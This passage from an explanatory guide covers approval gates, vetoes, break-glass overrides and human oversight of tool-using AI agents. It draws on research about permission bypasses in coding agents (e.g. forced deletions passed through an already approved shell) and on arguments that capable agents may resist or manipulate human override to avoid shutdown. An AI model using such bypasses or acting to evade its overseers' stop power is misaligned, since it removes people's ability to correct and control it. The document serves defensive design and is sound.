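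Apache also uses "lazy consensus", under which a proposer announces a plan and goes ahead if nobody objects within a set time, such as three days. The Apache Software Foundation's *Decision Making* page lists this as the usual rule for code changes, but a project can't use it if its policy requires review before changes go in. A code change can therefore need either explicit approval or only the absence of objections, depending on how cautious the project wants to be.

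Voters can also express mild or strong dislike without blocking anything. A vote of −0.9 means the voter strongly dislikes an idea but won't block it if everyone else wants it. Agents could use a similar signal to record a dissent, as long as the gate doesn't count it as a veto. Apache recommends whole-number votes on code changes, where the voter either approves or doesn't.

### When more agents means more ways around a veto

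The company's table works only if the software gives each role the powers listed for it in the table. AuthorityLens, the framework from Chen and colleagues, can check this, because a participant can block an outcome only by belonging to every minimal group that can bring about that outcome.

Suppose a payment to a new supplier requires both the payment agent and the security reviewer. If the company adds a fraud reviewer whose approval is also necessary, all three must act together. If it instead adds a second payment agent with direct access to the bank, that agent can pay the supplier alone, so the security reviewer loses its veto. If the second payment agent also needed the reviewer's approval, the reviewer would keep its veto, but the original payment agent could no longer stop the payment by refusing.

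Chen and colleagues use "authority separation" for adding a necessary participant and "authority replication" for adding an alternative one. They measure the difference with a score for each participant. For each outcome, a participant scores 1/*d*, where *d* is the size of the smallest minimal group that includes it, or 0 if it belongs to no such group. The participant's overall score is the average across all outcomes.

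In the mode of OpenAI's Codex that asks the user for approval, the main assistant can bring about 318 of the 599 test outcomes alone and 279 together with the user. Its power score is (318 + 279/2)/599, or 0.764. When it starts a copy of itself, the copy also scores 0.764, the original's score doesn't fall, and each can act without the other.

Some of the copies have names that understate what they can do. OpenCode's Explore agent is meant for looking around a codebase, but it can bring about every outcome that the main agent can. The systems' settings can also be misleading.

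| System and setting | Outcomes possible, out of 599 | Average number of participants required |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, user approval | 597 | 1.47 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 1.00 |
| OpenCode, Build or Plan | 537 | 1.00 |
| Gemini CLI, Default | 552 | 1.86 |
| Gemini CLI, Default with model review | 552 | 2.84 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo | 552 | 1.01 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo with model review | 552 | 1.99 |

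In the Yolo mode of Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, only seven outcomes need the user's confirmation. Turning on model review makes a second language model necessary for all but 11 of the 552 possible outcomes, without changing what the system can do. Gemini CLI's Plan mode, unlike OpenCode's, removes access to the command shell, which leaves only 76 outcomes possible.

A reviewer can also have more power than its title suggests. In Codex's automatic mode, a model called the Guardian reviews requests in place of the user. Chen and colleagues found that the Guardian could bring about 134 of the outcomes by itself, so it can do more than refuse.

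Chen and colleagues also found ways around checks on individual commands. Codex recognises a forced deletion and may send it for review, but the assistant could pass the same command through a shell that the system had already approved. It could then delete files inside the workspace without review. Codex's sandbox still blocked deletions outside the workspace, so those still needed the reviewer. OpenCode had no sandbox around its shell, and a similar trick removed the need for the user's approval even for files outside the workspace. Chen and colleagues reported these problems privately to both developers in September 2026, but that doesn't mean the developers have confirmed them.

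For the company, this means protecting the bank account itself as well as checking payment requests.

The study shows what particular versions of these products could do but doesn't measure how often they did it. It gives every outcome equal weight and counts a careless reviewer as a full participant. Chen and colleagues note that people approve most permission prompts, so an average of two participants may mean far fewer than two careful decisions. They could also have missed some routes, in which case the systems require less cooperation than the table shows.

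### Who decides which class an action belongs to?

A graded scheme has more ways to go wrong than a single rule, because someone has to classify each action. The bookkeeping agent shouldn't do it, since it could describe a permanent deletion as a correction. A language model that classifies actions from the agent's description has a similar weakness, because the wording of a proposal would affect the gate.

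A program should classify the action from facts that the proposer doesn't control, such as the tool, the amount and the destination account. Reid and colleagues suggest that automated policy can handle low-risk, reversible actions, while people review high-impact, irreversible, external, novel or low-confidence ones. A program can check an amount or a destination quite easily, but it is harder to specify what makes an action novel, and an agent's stated confidence may be wrong.

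Whether an action is reversible also depends on how far its effects have spread. The company can undo a correction to a record by restoring the old version, until it sends the figures to the tax office. Reid and colleagues point out that once an action crosses into another organisation, the sender can't reverse it alone and has to rely on cooperation, contracts or the law. The gate should therefore classify an action again just before it happens, in case circumstances have changed since the agent proposed it.

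Even a small error rate matters when a dangerous action can be mislabelled as a routine one. Suppose 5% of the actions labelled as drafts, with *L* = 1, are really deletions, with *L* = 99. The average loss from a harmful action with that label is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 99, or 5.9. With *C* = 1, the proper threshold falls from 50% to about 14%. The company would have to apply this lower threshold to every action labelled as a draft because it can't tell which ones are deletions.

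One way to limit the damage is to let reviewers move an action into a stricter class but allow only an authorised human to move it into a looser one. Reviewers could abuse this by labelling every draft a deletion, which would give them a veto they aren't supposed to have. The reclassification should therefore hold the action only until someone checks the label, and the company should count how often each reviewer is wrong.

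Putting all actions in the strictest class would be no safer, because reviewers would soon stop reading them properly. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and risk level. If the queue exceeds it, the company should slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. Reid and colleagues also suggest adding known errors to the queue to see whether reviewers catch them.

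### Splitting a large action into small ones

A limit based on size gives agents a reason to split up large actions. The security reviewer objected earlier to exempting small payments for this reason, and the threshold formula shows why splitting works. If wrongly stopping any payment costs $100, a $900 payment has a threshold of 10%. If it is split into ten payments of $90, the threshold for each becomes 100/190, or 53%. A reviewer that puts the chance of fraud at 20% should stop the single payment but would let all ten small ones through if it judged each separately, even though the company would lose $900 to fraud in either case.

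One remedy is to classify each payment by the total sent to the same account over, say, 30 days. But a fraudster with ten accounts can keep each total below the limit, so the company also needs a limit on total payments to all new accounts. Honest suppliers that make frequent deliveries will sometimes reach limits low enough to catch fraudsters.

Limits on individual agents don't help much if agents can copy themselves. Three payment agents with a daily limit of $5,000 each can spend $15,000 a day. In the AAM/5C model, agents draw their quotas from one shared count or from separate portions of it, so copies can't each spend the full amount. The company should likewise set its limit on the bank account rather than on each agent.

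Reid and colleagues discuss a related control for resources that several organisations share, in which the system slows or pauses requests when total use passes a threshold. The threshold is hidden so that agents can't stay just below it. They also suggest mandatory delays in markets where many agents may act at once. The company could adapt this by holding small payments to new accounts until the end of the day and sending them after someone has looked at the total.

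### Harmless steps that combine into a harmful whole

An action can also cause harm without any step being unusually large. Suppose the bookkeeping agent updates the bank details of a supplier that the company has paid for years, which counts as a record correction. The next day, the payment agent pays that supplier's regular invoice. If the new details came from a thief, the company loses the money, even though both steps looked routine.

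A simple fix for this case is to stop treating an account as known once it has been changed, so that the next payment goes through the checks for a new supplier. However, a list of such fixes can never be complete. With only 40 types of action, there are 780 possible pairs and 9,880 groups of three, before considering the order of the steps or which agents take them.

Testing each agent separately won't find these combinations either. Reid and colleagues stress that individually safe agents don't necessarily make a safe system, and they recommend testing all the agents together over many rounds. They also describe harms that emerge from many reasonable actions, with no single decisive step. For example, several agents might each use a reasonable amount of a shared daily allowance and exhaust it before the day is over. A reviewer could not have prevented this by objecting to one agent's request,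 because each request was reasonable on its own.

It's often easier to check the final result than each step. A fraudulent payment has to go through the bank however it came about, so a final check there can compare the payment with the original invoice and identify who last changed the account details. Reid and colleagues similarly recommend checking both each agent's part and the system's final output against the user's original task. Harms that don't pass through one final step are harder to catch. Ten draft reports might each reveal a harmless detail about a customer but together reveal the customer's identity, so the company would need to check what the same reader has already received.

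Strict classes also make it harder to act quickly. Suppose a faulty approval rule is blocking the payment that keeps the company's servers running. Loosening the rule requires signatures from two people, and only one of them is answering the phone. The servers will go down unless the company has arranged another way for a human to step in.

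## Keeping emergency overrides in human hands

Suppose the blocked payment is $3,000 to the hosting provider, which will switch off the company's servers at six o'clock if it isn't paid. The company could write a rule for this situation tomorrow, but rules cover only failures that someone foresaw, and the next emergency will probably be different.

More signatories would help. If each authorised person answers within the hour four times out of five, two people will both answer 64% of the time, while at least two out of three will answer 90% of the time. One emergency in ten would still lack two signatures within the hour, and extra signatories won't help if the software that checks signatures has failed, so the company needs a break-glass path.

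An agent could trigger an emergency override faster than a person could, but it could then bypass every hold, limit and veto by deciding that a situation was an emergency. Even without malice, an agent trained to finish its tasks may treat any missed deadline as an emergency, and so may an agent that has just read "final notice" on a fake invoice. If agents have 500 actions blocked a month and wrongly treat 1% of them as emergencies, five actions a month will skip every check.

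People make mistakes too, but the company can hold them responsible, and they are less likely to follow instructions hidden in an invoice. Agents should still be able to report an emergency, but whoever receives the report should confirm it from a source that agents can't edit, for example by phoning the hosting provider. Otherwise an agent could in effect trigger the override itself by making a convincing report.

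*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) offers a useful standard for any use of human authority. Each consequential action should be traceable to a person, stay within what that person delegated, and be open to challenge afterwards. The paper's review of 89 sources found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three conditions. The second is especially hard to meet in an emergency override, because the purpose of an override is to go beyond what anyone approved in advance.

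### Stopping an action and permitting a blocked one

People use "override" to mean both the power to stop an action that the rules would allow and the quite different power to carry out an action that the rules would block.

| | Stopping an allowed action | Permitting a blocked action |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Freeze all payments because an account looks compromised | Pay the hosting provider despite the faulty rule |
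| Usual cost of a mistake | Delay | Whatever harm the rule was there to prevent |
| What a thief could do with the key | Halt work | Take money or destroy records |
| Sensible holders | Many people, and some automatic checks | A few named people |

The power to permit an action is generally more dangerous than the power to stop one, because a mistaken permission removes protection from an action that the rules caught. A mistaken stop leaves the company's other protections in place. In the earlier example of giving a contractor's software full access to the bank account, a wrong block cost $100 and a wrong permission cost $99,900.

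Stopping a robot isn't always safe, because one that stops halfway through a movement may drop what it is carrying. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate layer of software that checks a robot's actions, monitors them, recovers from failures and lets a human take over. Because this layer is outside the agent, a stop doesn't depend on the agent reading a message and choosing to obey it.

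In simulated trials, the layer intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions. When conditions changed after an action had started, unsafe execution continued in 22.2% of cases, compared with 100% without the layer. A person with a stop button could catch some of the remaining failures, but only by noticing a problem the automatic monitor had missed.

### A break-glass request, step by step

He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Execution Broker*, describe an emergency path for companies whose agents change cloud systems, such as firewalls and databases. In normal operation, the agents hold no credentials that would let them make changes. An agent proposes a change, and a separate service assesses it and issues a signed certificate. The broker, a program that alone has the power to make changes, then checks that:

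- the signature is valid and the certificate hasn't expired;
- the request matches the change described in the certificate;
- the certificate was issued under the current policy, and nobody has revoked it since;
- the live system still looks much as it did at the time of the assessment;
- nobody has used the certificate before;
- the cloud platform or the broker itself can enforce every limit in the certificate.

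If everything passes, the broker creates a temporary credential for that one change. If it can't reach the service that tracks revocations, it refuses all requests once its stored information is five seconds old. This is a sensible default, but a network fault can then block the change that would repair the network.

For such cases, He and Yu add a break-glass path. At the imaginary company, it would work like this:

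1. The finance director logs in with an emergency credential that no agent can use and that is separate from the ordinary system of certificates.
2. The director signs an override request for the $3,000 payment to the hosting provider.
3. The broker checks the signature against its list of administrative keys.
4. The broker checks whether the emergency policy authorises the payment. A valid signature isn't enough. If the policy covers only payments to known suppliers, the broker will refuse a signed request to delete the accounts.
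5. The broker makes the payment, sends an alert and writes a permanent, high-priority entry in the log.

The design lets whoever runs the system set the emergency policy. The company could cap the amount, list the accounts that may receive money, and make each permission expire after an hour. It should also decide who gets the alert and when that person must review the payment. The alert should go to someone besides the finance director, who already knows about the payment.

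The override path has two weak points, the broker and the person with the key. The broker verifies each override, so it can't process one if it has crashed. He and Yu acknowledge that an outage would block every agent's changes, and they recommend running backup copies. The company might also want a route that bypasses the broker, such as a standing arrangement with its bank. He and Yu explicitly don't trust local administrators, who might attempt a malicious override, but an administrator with a valid key can do anything the emergency policy allows. A tighter policy limits the damage such a person can do but covers fewer unforeseen emergencies.

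#### Why the guarantee leaves this path out

He and Yu's main theorem is that an agent can't change a production system unless its request matches a valid certificate and passes the broker's other checks. They argue by contradiction. Suppose an agent made a change without meeting these conditions. If the request went directly to the cloud platform, the platform would reject it, because agents have no credentials for making changes. If it went through the broker, at least one check would fail, and the broker would not create the temporary credential needed for the change.

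A break-glass payment has no such certificate, so one emergency payment would disprove the theorem if it covered every change to the system. For this reason, He and Yu limit the theorem to changes caused by agents and assume that agents never share the emergency credentials.

The limit is reasonable, but the guarantee holds only if that assumption is true. If the finance director saves the emergency key in a file that the bookkeeping agent can read, the agent can make payments that the theorem rules out. The theorem also offers no protection against an agent that persuades the director to sign.

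The evidence for the two kinds of override is uneven as well. The researchers ran 1,000 cases in each of nine scenarios, including forged requests, reused certificates and lost connections, and the prototype blocked every unauthorised change. None of the scenarios used the break-glass path. The researchers did test a power to stop, which lets an operator cancel all outstanding certificates by advancing a shared counter. The broker began rejecting the certificates after 2.6 seconds on average and 5.2 seconds at most. Advancing the counter doesn't cancel temporary credentials the broker has already created. On Amazon's cloud these last 15 minutes, although each works only for a narrow purpose.

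### Giving the power to a panel

One person with emergency override power can act quickly, but can also be bribed, deceived or wrong. In *AgentCity*, Ruan and Zhang (2026) propose giving the power to a group instead. In their proposed economy, agents with different owners write the rules for their own tasks, software carries out the tasks, and humans judge disputes. A human Override Panel can freeze or unfreeze operations, change the founding rules, and order sanctions against the owner of an offending agent.

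Software can also freeze a suspicious operation automatically and refer the case to the humans. This divides the work well, because a machine can stop an action instantly, while people make the more dangerous decision to let it continue.

The panel needs a quorum of at least five members to make a decision, and Ruan and Zhang recommend seven. Anyone connected to a participating agent has a conflict of interest and can't take part. No member may be the sole approver of more than two consecutive decisions of the same type, although it's unclear how a panel with a quorum of five would have a sole approver. A two-thirds majority can confiscate a misbehaving member's deposit.

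These deposits are also meant to prevent bribery. If the quorum is *q* and a mission is worth *V*, each member deposits *V*/*q*. A briber has to compensate two-thirds of the members, rounded up, for the deposits they put at risk. That costs 4/5 of the mission's value with a quorum of five, and 5/7 with a quorum of seven. Ruan and Zhang conclude that bribery would be irrational. But on these figures, a briber who could capture the mission's full value would still keep 20% or 29% of it as profit.

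A quorum also takes time to assemble. If each member responds within an hour four times out of five, a five-member panel that needs all five will have its quorum within the hour only 33% of the time. With eight members to draw on, at least five will respond 94% of the time. A company with a handful of employees can't run a panel like this. It could instead treat payments as it treats approval rules, so that any authorised person can freeze them alone but a second person has to agree to release them. Ruan and Zhang's planned experiment uses simulated human judges, so it won't show how quickly or how well real people make these decisions.

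### An emergency stop in a chemistry laboratory

In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) built an emergency stop for an agent that decides which chemical samples to measure on a real instrument and interprets the results. A researcher approves the goal, the method, the samples and the maximum number of injections (each measures one sample). The agent can then work within those limits without asking again.

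Pressing the emergency stop withdraws the agent's permission to act on its own and blocks new measurements. It also prevents incoming results from waking the agent until a human releases the stop. A measurement already running continues to the end. Another control, called Stop, cancels what the agent is currently doing but leaves the rest of the campaign in place.

Letting a measurement finish is fairly harmless, because it uses a few minutes and a tiny amount of liquid. Letting a bank transfer finish would be much worse, because the money would be gone. The company therefore needs to know when each kind of action can no longer be cancelled, and the payment agent should pause before that point for long enough that someone can intervene.

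During the laboratory campaign, the agent once worked for 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message from a researcher, submitting 13 samples and analysing 16 results. Automatic checks refused or postponed 12 of its 465 tool calls over the campaign, but nobody used the emergency stop or the Stop control. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that both remain untested in physical operation. An organisation that relies on a stop button should test it in occasional drills, preferably while the agent is working.

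The campaign did include an override of the other kind. About 20 minutes after approving the limits, the researcher asked the agent to measure every sample and raised the maximum from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went straight into the campaign's record without passing through the approval step. It did no harm, and the campaign used exactly 20 injections, but the same shortcut could have raised the limit to any number. People will bypass an approval step if it gives them no way to make reasonable exceptions.

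### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, and remain aware that people tend to trust machines too much. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

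In Article 14, "override" means rejecting what the system has produced. The article doesn't require an emergency route for carrying out an action that the system has blocked, so a company could comply without having one. It also applies only to high-risk systems. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes screening job applicants, but an agent that only pays invoices probably falls outside it.

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

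Checking separately matters because the second checker is then less likely to repeat the first one's mistakes. If each checker wrongly confirms 10% of false matches, two independent checks let through 1%, but the figure stays at 10% if the second checker always agrees with the first. The same would be true of two people signing an emergency payment, so the second signatory should look at the evidence before learning what the first one decided.

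These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review (2026) reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties for listed high-risk uses, including hiring and remote biometric identification, now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI in certain products already covered by EU safety laws, such as lifts and toys, apply from 2 August 2028.

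### How people use emergency powers

Hospitals have long used break-glass access. A doctor may urgently need the records of an unconscious patient assigned to another doctor, so many systems let staff open records they couldn't normally see if they give a reason. The system logs the access for later review.

Røstad and Edsberg (2006) examined such logs from Norway in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs*. In one month, staff used the exception route for more than half of the patients in the data, and over 40% of users used it at least once. Røstad and Edsberg concluded that this was too common to count as an exception. They also considered it infeasible to audit the log for misuse, because it was so large and the recorded reasons were often standard phrases that explained little.

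The study is old and covers one health system, so its rates may not apply elsewhere. Frequent use doesn't prove that staff were snooping, because hospital work is unpredictable and many of them probably had a good medical reason to open the record. The ordinary rules may have been too narrow for the work.

Routine use makes an emergency path much less useful as a safeguard. Suppose the company's staff use theirs twice a month. The reviewer can spend an hour on each case and will probably notice a theft. If staff use it 300 times a month because the ordinary rules are slow, reviewing each case for 15 minutes would take 75 hours. A reviewer who checks 20 of the 300 cases at random has less than a 7% chance of picking the one theft. People also stop paying attention to alerts, and the thief's request no longer stands out.

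Coding agents provide more recent evidence about human approval, although their permission requests are routine rather than emergencies. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 93% of requests. That rate could reflect rubber-stamping, or it could mean that most requests were harmless. If only 1% of requests were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them. To tell careful users from careless ones, a researcher would need to know how many harmful requests each group approved.

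Another Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), suggests that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users let the agent run without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something looked wrong, or they may have given the agent harder tasks. The data come from the company that makes the product and don't show whether the interruptions came in time.

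The company should avoid asking the finance director to approve many ordinary actions through the emergency path. After each use, it should decide what to do about the rule that made the override necessary. If the faulty approval rule blocks the hosting payment again next month, the company should fix the rule through the ordinary process. A hard cap on emergency uses would be riskier, because a real emergency might come just after the company had reached the cap.

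#### Limiting what the emergency path opens

Another way to discourage casual use is to limit the information an override exposes. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (Muslim and Grégoire, 2026) describes a system for patient records that does this. A clinician's emergency request includes biometric proof of the patient's identity and measurements such as heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen. The system infers the patient's condition from these and releases a short summary of the relevant information, without letting the clinician choose which record to open.

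In simulations with synthetic data, the system withheld most of the irrelevant parts of the record while still showing what was clinically essential. An employee who requested a record out of curiosity would gain little, and couldn't easily make the request without the patient present.

The drawback is that a program has to recognise the emergency. A patient who has just taken an overdose may still have normal measurements, and the crucial information may be in a psychiatric note that the system treats as irrelevant. The company would face the same problem if it opened the emergency path only after a monitoring program reported a server failure, because at five o'clock the servers are still running. It is therefore safer to limit what the path can do than to set fixed conditions for opening it.

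### When a person authorises something unlawful

A person who holds the override can still misuse it. The finance director could declare an emergency and send money to a relative, or order the agents to hide a loss from the tax office.

In *The Constitutional AI Protocol (CAP) for Agentic AI Systems*, Sato (2026) proposes testing each action against a list of prohibitions when the agent requests it and again after a person approves it. For example, if a manager approved a trade that matched a rule against market manipulation, the system could refuse to carry it out and record the attempt. The manager could then submit a different decision.

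The prohibitions come in several tiers. Nobody can authorise anything in the strictest tier, which covers only child sexual abuse material and helping to commit genocide. Other prohibitions based on international treaties allow exceptions for particular organisations. A government defence laboratory, for instance, could get clearance to work with materials that the rules on weapons of mass destruction would otherwise forbid. An approver can also override prohibitions based on national law by citing a legal basis, which goes into the log. The last tier consists of ethical rules that an organisation adopts voluntarily.

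The protocol is an individual Internet-Draft, a document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many internet standards. The draft has no standards status, and the June 2026 version expires in December unless someone replaces it.

Sato says that the protocol doesn't interpret the law. Lawyers and engineers have to turn each law into a pattern that software can match, much as banks compare payments with a list of sanctioned people. This works well when the forbidden thing is easy to recognise, but a payment to the director's relative looks like any other payment, so the protocol would miss it unless somebody had already listed the account. It's also hard to keep prohibitions absolute. The draft's summary calls the treaty-based prohibitions unconditional, but since its second version the draft has included a procedure for clearing most of them.

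A short list of absolute prohibitions still seems worthwhile, because it is very hard to imagine an emergency that would require one of those acts. For ordinary fraud, requiring a second person's signature and a prompt review by someone outside the finance department will protect the company better.

### When the agent has a reason to avoid the override

The other challenge comes from the agent. If a person can stop it at any time, its plans may fail even if it carries them out well. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that a sufficiently capable agent would treat this possibility as a disadvantage, whatever its goal.

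Suppose a goal is worth 100 to the agent, and there is a 5% chance that a human will stop the agent before it achieves anything. The expected value is then 95. Cutting the chance of a stop to 1% would raise this to 99, so the agent has some reason to do so if it loses less than 4 in value by doing it. It could do this without attacking anyone, by making itself indispensable so that nobody dares to switch it off, or by influencing the people in charge so that they never want to.

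A benevolent goal doesn't remove this incentive. An agent that cares about human welfare has no reason to kill the people it serves, but it could still try to make sure they never use their override. Clark adds that this can reduce total welfare very little if few people hold the override. Suppose an agent wants to maximise the total welfare of 1,000 people, two of whom can override it. Even if controlling those two destroyed all their welfare, the total would fall by only 0.2%. If escaping the override raised the agent's expected achievement by 1%, the agent would still gain overall. Under Clark's assumptions, at least ten of the 1,000 people would have to hold the override for the loss to match the gain.

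This conflicts with the advice to let only a few people permit blocked actions. The conflict is smaller for the power to stop, which the company can share much more widely.

The calculation depends on strong assumptions. The agent must add up everyone's welfare with equal weight, see no value in being corrected, and have consistent preferences over all outcomes, which today's language models may not have. The harm must also affect only the people the agent controls. Clark accepts that the argument shows an incentive but not how strongly an agent would act on it, and that nobody yet knows whether leading AI systems represent shutdown as a loss.

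The assumption about correction matters most. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017) drop it in *The Off-Switch Game*, a model in which an agent wants what a person wants but is unsure what that is. The agent can act, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide. If *U* is the action's true value to the person, acting is worth *E*[*U*] on average and switching off is worth 0. A person who always judges correctly will allow the action only when *U* is positive, so waiting is worth

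*E*[max(*U*, 0)]

Waiting for a reliable human to decide is never worth less than acting or switching off. Suppose a payment agent estimates a 70% chance that a payment is worth 10 to the company and a 30% chance that it would cost 15. Acting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15, or 2.5. Waiting for a reliable finance director is worth 0.7 × 10, or 7, because the director will stop the bad payment. The agent therefore leaves the override alone.

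That preference depends on the agent's doubt and the director's judgement. If the director decides wrongly with probability *e*, whether the payment is good or bad, waiting is worth 7 − 11.5*e*, which is better than acting if *e* is below about 39%. But if the agent is 99% sure that the payment is good, acting is worth 9.75, and waiting is better only if the director is wrong less than 1.5% of the time. An agent that is nearly certain therefore has little reason to wait for a fallible overseer, which is close to the case Clark describes.

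If the director approves everything, even an uncertain agent has no reason to wait. In the 70% example, waiting would be worth 2.5, the same as acting, and any delay would make waiting the worse choice. Careful review therefore gives an uncertain agent a reason to accept oversight, as well as catching bad payments.

In the model, the agent shares the person's interests and waits for an honest decision. An agent with its own goal might instead try to influence that decision. If it could write requests the finance director always signed, it would not need to steal the emergency key.

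## Should the reasons given in an objection affect the decision?

Suppose the security reviewer objects to two supplier payments, the first because the invoice gives a different bank account from the one in the supplier's contract, and the second because the invoice uses an unusual font. A person would probably stop the first payment and release the second. A content-blind gate ignores the wording of objections, so it has to treat both payments alike.

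People who want reasons to count think a gate that ignores them has an obvious defect, because it treats serious and frivolous objections alike. Their opponents reply that anyone can write that two bank accounts don't match, whether or not it's true, and that a language model can explain a wrong conclusion as fluently as a right one.

The earlier fraud figures allow a rough estimate of how much using the reasons could save. Suppose the security reviewer reports a mismatched account for 30 of the 60 frauds and 5 of the 495 honest payments it objected to. The chance of fraud is then 86% when the reviewer reports a mismatch and 5.8% when it objects for any other reason. A gate that uses the reasons could block the 35 payments with a reported mismatch and hold the other 520 for a phone call. As before, assume that a wrong block costs $100, a missed fraud $900 and a hold $20, and that the call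 exposes nine frauds in ten. This policy then costs $13,600. A gate that ignores the reasons would do best to hold all 555 payments, which costs $16,500.

Reading the reasons therefore saves $2,900 if they are honest. If the reviewer claims a mismatch in every objection, the gate stops all 555 payments and the wrong blocks cost $49,500, which is $33,000 worse than ignoring the reasons. On these figures, the company should let the gate read reasons only if the chance of the reviewer doing this is below about 8%. Other figures would change the break-even point, but much of the dispute is about how often reasons mislead their readers.

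### Evidence for ignoring the wording

de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González (2026), in *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance*, compared a policy that a model reads with rules that code enforces. They work at the Santander lab that ran the trial with six reviewers and six proposals. They generated 300 synthetic banking cases, each with a risk score, an amount, any regulatory warnings and a measure of how complete the file was. The model, Llama 3.1 70B, had to approve, approve with conditions, escalate, defer or decline each case, and explain why.

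In the first arrangement, the model read the policy and applied it. In the second, code outside the model also decided the clear cases, such as escalating any transaction above $1 million with a risk score above 0.7. Among other checks, the code sent back explanations that were too short or repetitive.

| Measure | Model applies the policy | Code enforces rules |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 42.2% | 90.9% |
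| Agreement with the correct decisions (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| Deferrals that said too little to be useful | 27.3% | 7.4% |
| Average information in a deferral (0 to 1) | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| Decisions that changed when the researchers reworded the case | 33.3% | 26.0% |

Most of these results are biased in favor of the rules. The correct answers came from a formula based on similar thresholds, which gave the rules an advantage. The researchers also gave every deferral the rules produced full marks for information. The model's own deferrals didn't improve, and about 41% of them still contained too little information in the second arrangement. The fall from 27.3% to 7.4% wasn't statistically significant, because the model deferred few cases when it applied the policy itself.

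The rules decided 32.7% of the cases, so they can account for at most 32.7 points of the 48.7-point rise in accuracy. At least 16 points must have come from cases that the model still decided, with the other checks in place.

The rewording test bears most directly on objections. The researchers reworded each case without changing any numbers, and a third of the model's decisions changed. Wording can't affect a fixed rule, so in the second arrangement the changes must all have come from the cases that the rules left to the model, where about 39% of decisions changed. If a model judges whether an objection is serious, its answer may likewise depend on how well the objection is written.

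However, applying rules requires the relevant facts. When the researchers removed information from the files, accuracy fell to 38.8% with the rules and 33.1% without them. With the rules, many of these cases were deferred with an explanation of what was missing. The correct answers were based on the complete files, so a sensible deferral could count as an error.

Rules outside the reviewer can also keep working when the reviewer fails. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, ran 60 tasks three times with one model. When an attacker controlled the reviewing agent, outside enforcement cut the share of unauthorised actions that went ahead from 100% to zero. In other trials, the reviewer worked normally but had received misleading text. It approved no unauthorised actions, but it blocked 49.1% of the legitimate tasks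 (95% confidence interval: 28% to 70%). The outside rules couldn't unblock those tasks because they could only withhold permission. A content-blind gate can therefore contain a reviewer that approves too much, but it will also enforce a reviewer's mistaken objections.

A written warning may also go to the agent that is causing the problem. In *ClawSentry*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor for coding agents on tasks that included harmful add-on packages. When the monitor flagged a package, it either blocked it or let it in with a caution in the package's documentation. The agent did harm in 8.5% of cases with the block (5 of 59) and 24.6% with the caution (14 of 57). It completed 11 tasks with the block and 12 with the caution, so blocking prevented very little useful work.

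But a warning given while the agent was working did nearly as well as the block, with harm in 6 of 57 cases. Where a warning appears may therefore matter as much as whether it is binding. The comparison used only one agent. It also included only harmful packages, so it can't show how much sound work a hard block would stop.

### Advice and authority

Even when a gate ignores wording, agents can still act on one another's words. How often they do so varies widely by model. In the trials by Zhu and colleagues where Nemotron and Llama often requested a forbidden action, GPT-5.4 requested it only 0.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 never did.

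The researchers also paired their tasks so that the same claim was true in one version and false in the other. The agent saw identical evidence in both, so it couldn't tell which version it was in. In a study of 24 tasks, an authenticated message that delegated authority made Claude and Nemotron 33 to 42 points more likely to act on a false claim. It increased their willingness to act on a true claim by about as much, even though it gave them no better grounds for acting.

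In another study with 60 tasks, telling the agent that the source's identity had been verified had no such effect. Llama still acted on 98.3% of the false claims, while Nemotron's rate fell from 50% to 0%. Nemotron also became much less willing to act on true claims. Cues about a source can evidently push a model in either direction, so a builder can't assume that a model will give a well-credentialed objection the weight it deserves.

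Formal signals can also be attacked, by targeting the signers instead of the text. If an action needs *k* signatures out of *n*, an attacker has to control *k* signers to authorise a false claim, a number Zhu and colleagues call the authority cut. Blocking a true claim takes *n* − *k* + 1 signers, since that leaves too few others to approve it. With two signatures out of three, both numbers are two. If the company requires all three, an attacker needs three signers to pay a fraudster but only one to block payment to an honest supplier.

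### When a valid approval covers the wrong decision

Suppose the finance director asks the bookkeeping agent to pay a supplier once somebody has confirmed the bank account. The agent prepares a payment request but leaves out the condition. The reviewers approve the request with valid signatures, and the money goes out. An objection about the missing condition would convince anyone who read it, but a gate that ignores the content of objections would still let the payment through unless the objector had the power to stop or hold it.

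Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with synthetic business tasks in *Signed but Not Safe*. One agent read a user's request and passed on its requirements. Two others made proposals, and a fourth combined them into a decision. In some runs, the first agent passed on the requirements as ordinary text or structured data. In others, it copied each requirement word for word and added a formula that code could check. Trusted software then signed the list of requirements, rejected it if it had changed since, and tested the final decision against it.

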